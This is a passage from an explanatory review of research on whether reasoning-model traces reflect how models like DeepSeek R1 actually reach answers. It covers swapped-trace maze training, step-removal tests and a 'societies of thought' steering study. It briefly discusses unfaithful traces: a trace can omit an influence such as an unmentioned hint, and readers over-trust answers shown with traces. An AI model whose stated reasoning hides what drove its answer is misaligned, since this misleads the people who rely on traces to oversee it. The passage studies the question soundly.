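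For some models, traces and answers were still closely linked. The model trained on loop-free mazes with correct traces produced a valid trace for 97.7% of the mazes of that type that it solved. In a separate test with longer searches than any in training, that share fell to 51.8% on the hardest mazes. Imitating A* is also difficult, and many outputs reached the length limit without a solution, which might explain part of the advantage of swapped traces.

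Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy fell when they added a small share of swapped traces and recovered as that share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. The drop also suggests that the models do not simply ignore their traces. If they did, adding irrelevant ones should not lower accuracy.

Kambhampati and colleagues report similar results for larger models. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on question answering, and the models trained on incorrect steps with correct final answers did better than those trained on correct steps. Another study found that, of the kinds of trace it compared, R1's were the best for training other models, but people rated them the least interpretable. In a third study, people were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they were shown a trace or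 a summary. That result is about readers, but it is a reason to distrust one's first impression of a sensible-looking trace.

### How far step removal answers the objection

The swapped traces show that text can help a model even when it doesn't mean the same thing to the model as to a reader, but they don't show that R1's text works this way. Experiments that remove or replace steps test this more directly, because they change the trace of a model that has already been trained.

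For example, Bogdan and colleagues found that the suggestion to convert a number to decimal was very important. Its effect is expected if the content of a step matters and hard to explain if the trace only gives the model more tokens to compute with, so it supports the working reading for at least some steps.

Step removal has limits as a reply to Kambhampati and colleagues. It cannot show that a step follows logically from the ones before it, because removing a wrong step can change the answer too. It also cannot detect an influence that is absent from the trace, such as an unmentioned hint. And a check that has no effect when removed may still have been a real check that found nothing wrong, as when a person rereads a correct calculation and keeps the same answer.

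The maze models also differ from R1 in ways that may matter. They have about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they were trained only on mazes. In the swapped data, no entry was usefully related to the maze it came with. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on trillions of tokens of text in which a word like "wait" often precedes a correction, so R1 started with some of the ordinary connections between words and what follows them.

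Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, and describe the results as largely consistent with those from the small models. This makes it less likely that the effect is limited to models trained only on mazes, although the researchers acknowledge that Qwen3's unknown training data and methods could have affected the results.

### A conversation between perspectives

If a trace shows how the model thinks, the usual categories of problem solving may not describe it best. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe traces as conversations between different points of view in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They collected responses to 8,262 problems from R1-0528, QwQ-32B and four ordinary models, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro count four conversational behaviours in them.

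The table shows how many percentage points more often these behaviours occurred in each reasoning model than in its ordinary counterpart, after controlling for the problem and the length of the trace. The last column gives the intraclass correlation between Gemini's counts and a person's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Behaviour | Example or definition | R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen2.5-32B | Agreement |
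|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | "Why...? Because..." | +34.5 | +45.9 | 0.63 |
| Perspective shift | A move to another idea or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 | 0.74 |
| Conflict of perspectives | "Wait, that can't be right" | not reported | +29.3 | 0.86 |
| Reconciliation | "Combining these insights" | +19.1 | +34.4 | 0.66 |

These categories overlap with the ones they might replace. "Wait, that can't be right" would probably count as Monitor or Verify in ThinkARM, and a perspective shift would often count as Explore. Calling the same sentences a conversation adds the claim that they come from different speakers.

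Kim and colleagues tested for speakers by having Gemini divide each trace into voices and fill in a short personality questionnaire for each one. Gemini identified five voices in a chemistry problem, including a critical verifier with low agreeableness. R1's voices differed from one another more than DeepSeek-V3's did. The researchers checked the method on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. But those debates had several speakers, so the check does not show whether Gemini would also find several voices in the notes of one person who keeps changing their mind.

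Kim and colleagues' steering experiment comes closer to testing whether conversation helps. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and chose one feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversational text. They added this feature to the model's activations or subtracted it while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles.

| Steering | Puzzles solved |
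|---|---|
| Feature subtracted | 23.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Feature added | 54.8% |

Adding the feature doubled accuracy and made all four conversational behaviours more common. It also produced about six more verifications per trace, more backtracking and more subgoals. Kim and colleagues estimate a direct effect on accuracy of 0.228 and an indirect effect of 0.066 through behaviours such as verification, which would mean that a little over a fifth of the improvement came through those behaviours.

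The experiment shows that something connected with this feature helps the distilled model on Countdown, where extra attempts take little effort and are easy to check. It is weaker evidence that conversation itself helps. Adding a randomly chosen conversational feature raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than adding a random non-conversational one. Subtracting the surprise feature reduced all four conversational behaviours but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. If the exchange between perspectives contributed much to accuracy in unsteered traces, one would expect a larger drop.

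Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems, then trained them on Countdown with reinforcement learning. After 40 steps, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 38% accuracy with dialogues and 28% with monologues. After 150 steps, Llama-3.2-3B reached 40% with dialogues and about 18% with monologues.

Kambhampati and colleagues object that analyses like this one do not directly connect a trace's content to the final result. The steering and training experiments partly address this objection, but neither used R1 itself. The dialogues may also have contained more alternatives and checks than the monologues, and Gandhi and colleagues had already found that both help on Countdown. Comparing the dialogues with monologues that have the same number of each would show whether the second speaker adds anything.
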